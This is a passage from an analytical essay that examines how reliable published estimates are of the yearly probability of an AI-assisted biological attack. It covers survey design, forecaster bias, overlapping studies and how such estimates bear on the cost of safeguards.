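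Those numbers are so large because only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If every question instead concerned an event with a true probability of 0.3%, about 1.5 events would occur on average among 500 independent questions, while a forecaster who always said 1.5% would expect 7.5. Several hundred questions would usually be enough to show that her forecasts were too high. Tournament organisers could build such a test from unlikely events in business, weather and politics, and learn in a few years who exaggerates small probabilities. They still wouldn't know whether the forecasters who did well would also be accurate about biological attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with the example of a good election forecaster who predicts that aliens will land.

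Narayanan and Kapoor criticize estimates of human extinction caused by AI, for which they see no useful past cases and no reliable theory. Their criticism applies less to estimates of epidemics, because Righetti can count graduates and epidemiologists have a tested theory of how outbreaks grow or die out. But Righetti's figure for intent is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call feelings dressed up as numbers, and his overall estimate is no more reliable than that figure.

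JASON advised working on smaller, well-defined, testable pieces of the problem. The Active Site trial did this for one factor. Its organisers' forecasts, like the survey's forecasts of when AI would match top virologists, proved wrong within months, but a forecast of the yearly risk won't be corrected as quickly.

### Small numbers on a questionnaire

A respondent may hold a sensible opinion and still write down the wrong number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few people are trained to handle very small probabilities, and that most sort them into rough categories such as "insignificantly small". Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They think that number was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist.

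The format of the answer can make this worse. If a form accepts only whole percentages, the lowest answer above zero is 1%, more than three times the median baseline in the Institute's surveys. Someone who believes the probability is 0.2% has to enter either 0% or 1%, which is five times too high. If the form asks for odds instead, 0.3% becomes "1 in 333" and 1.5% becomes "1 in 67". A respondent who thinks in odds may find it more natural to consider 1 in 10,000 than to type 0.01%.

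Slips also tend to raise the average, because a small probability can be overstated by much more than it can be understated. If two of 46 experts wrote 10% when they meant 0.1%, the group's mean would rise by about 0.43 percentage points, more than the 0.3% baseline, while the median would hardly change.

Surveyors can give respondents familiar probabilities for comparison, as Righetti did for his reviewers. This helps respondents avoid mistakes of a factor of ten or a hundred, but it may also bias their answers towards the examples. A reviewer who has just read that a pandemic the size of COVID-19 has a 1% chance per year may hesitate to give a lone actor's attack a higher probability. Surveyors could measure such effects by randomly assigning respondents to answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples, and comparing the medians.

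A decomposition model still uses small numbers, but its users can convert some of them into counts, which are much easier to judge. For example, Righetti's rate of intent among science graduates, 0.03 per million a year, works out to 18 attempts in thirty years.

### Shared people and shared data

Righetti's results and the Institute's look like two separate lines of evidence, but many of the same people worked on both. Besides co-writing the 2025 survey and drawing both data and five of his reviewers from it, he was a senior author of the Active Site trial, whose result the Institute asked forecasters to predict. The people Righetti thanks for discussions include Seth Donoughe, another co-author of the survey, and Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial. (He notes that their help doesn't imply agreement.)

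When several estimates tend to err in the same direction, adding more of them improves the average very little. If n estimates are equally uncertain and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation in this field, so 0.8 is only an illustration. But people who read the same case studies and attend the same workshops could easily make the same mistake about terrorists' motives.

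The overlap in data probably matters less than the overlap in people. Righetti used the survey answers to help choose science graduates' rate of laboratory success, but halving that rate would lower his baseline only from 0.16% to 0.15%. He relied on the survey much less for PhDs' laboratory success and for intent, which affect the baseline more.

Researchers who work more independently can disagree sharply. Righetti notes that Bunn and Mueller reached vastly different conclusions from similar models of nuclear terrorism, as did Fouchier and Klotz from similar models of laboratory accidents. The published estimates of AI's effect might differ just as much if a sceptic had built one of them.

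### Who agrees to answer

People who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it, and probably more likely to spend hours on a survey about it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this kind of bias among both AI researchers and forecasters. They argue that forecasting attracts people who already worry about AI, because the forecasting community overlaps with communities concerned about existential risk.

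Taking the median does not protect against a sample that leans one way. If opinion is split, a modest difference in willingness to answer can change the median a lot. Suppose 60% of specialists put the yearly risk at 0.1% and 40% put it at 1%, so the median for the whole group is 0.1%. If the more worried specialists are twice as likely to respond, they supply 57% of the answers, and the median rises to 1%. The mean rises much less, from 0.46% to 0.61%.

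The superforecasters are a partial check on the experts, since the Institute chose them for their records in geopolitical forecasting, not for an interest in biology. Their 2025 baseline was 0.38%, slightly above the experts' 0.3%. That is evidence against a large upward bias among the experts, unless the superforecasters who agreed to take part were also unusually worried, as Narayanan and Kapoor would suspect.

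Selection could also lower the estimates. Officials with access to secret intelligence may be unable to take part, and some biologists who consider the risk high may refuse to discuss it in writing. Surveyors could make this effect easier to judge by publishing how many people they invited. When someone declines, they could still ask one short question about that person's level of concern.

### Levels and ratios

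These objections affect some figures more than others. Someone who triples every small probability would report 0.3% and 1.5% instead of 0.1% and 0.5%. Both yearly figures would be three times too high, but the ratio between them would still be five.

| Objection | Yearly probability | Ratio with AI to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers adapt | Unreliable, because intent is a guess | Unreliable if AI changes who tries |
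| Nobody can score the forecast | Can't be checked within a lifetime | Can't be observed, but trials can test part of it |
| People misstate small probabilities | Often wrong, probably too high on average | Mostly survives, except near the lowest allowed answer |
| The studies overlap | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Worried people volunteer | Probably too high | Too high if they also expect more from AI |

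Ratios are hard to score because once AI has reached a threshold, nobody can observe how many epidemics there would have been if it hadn't. Respondents who avoid writing very low probabilities can also distort a ratio. For example, someone who thinks AI would raise the risk from 0.01% to 0.05%, but never writes less than 0.1%, would answer 0.1% both times and appear to expect no effect.

Because the studies overlap, several similar estimates should raise a reader's confidence less than they would if the studies were independent, though the overlap doesn't make any particular estimate wrong.

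On balance, estimates of the factor by which AI raises the yearly probability can be trusted somewhat more than estimates of the probability itself, mainly because errors in the number of attackers or the take-off probability cancel out. They are most reliable where they depend on laboratory success, which researchers can measure, and least reliable where they depend on AI making more people willing to attack.

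### Why estimate anyway

Righetti's six-factor model is easier to defend as an aid to thinking than as a prediction. Two people can agree that an attack is "unlikely" when one means 0.01% a year and the other means 5%. If both have to estimate each of the six factors, they may find that they agree about laboratories and disagree only about motives. Righetti has put the model online so that readers can enter their own values. JASON calls something similar an insight model, which helps experts organise their thinking and notice gaps in their knowledge, and recommends judging such a model by whether experts find it useful.

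The National Research Council criticized DHS but still wanted it to use numbers. DHS had published only relative scores, which showed that one threat was worse than another but not how bad either was. The Council thought that precise levels of risk were neither possible nor necessary, but that decision-makers needed "some sense of the magnitude".

They need it because a decision about safeguards implies a number even if no one states it. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and an epidemic would kill a million people. If preventing a death is worth $8.75 million, Righetti's figure, the safeguard pays for itself by lowering the annual probability of the epidemic by about 0.001 percentage points. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the safeguard would prevent fewer than one such epidemic every 87,000 years.

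If the safeguard removed a tenth of the 0.9 percentage points that Righetti attributes to AI, it would be worth its cost even if his figure were nearly 80 times too high. If it cost $10 billion a year instead, it wouldn't be worth it even if his figure were right. A rough estimate is therefore good enough for some decisions but doesn't help with others.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that in calculations like this, even a made-up probability can justify almost any restriction if the imagined losses are large enough. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a survey median isn't one. They would prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Brown and Cox similarly recommend hedging against what attackers might know and making essential systems more resilient. Better outbreak detection fits both recommendations,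 since it would also help against natural epidemics. Restricting the release of AI models doesn't, because its benefit depends largely on how much risk the models add.
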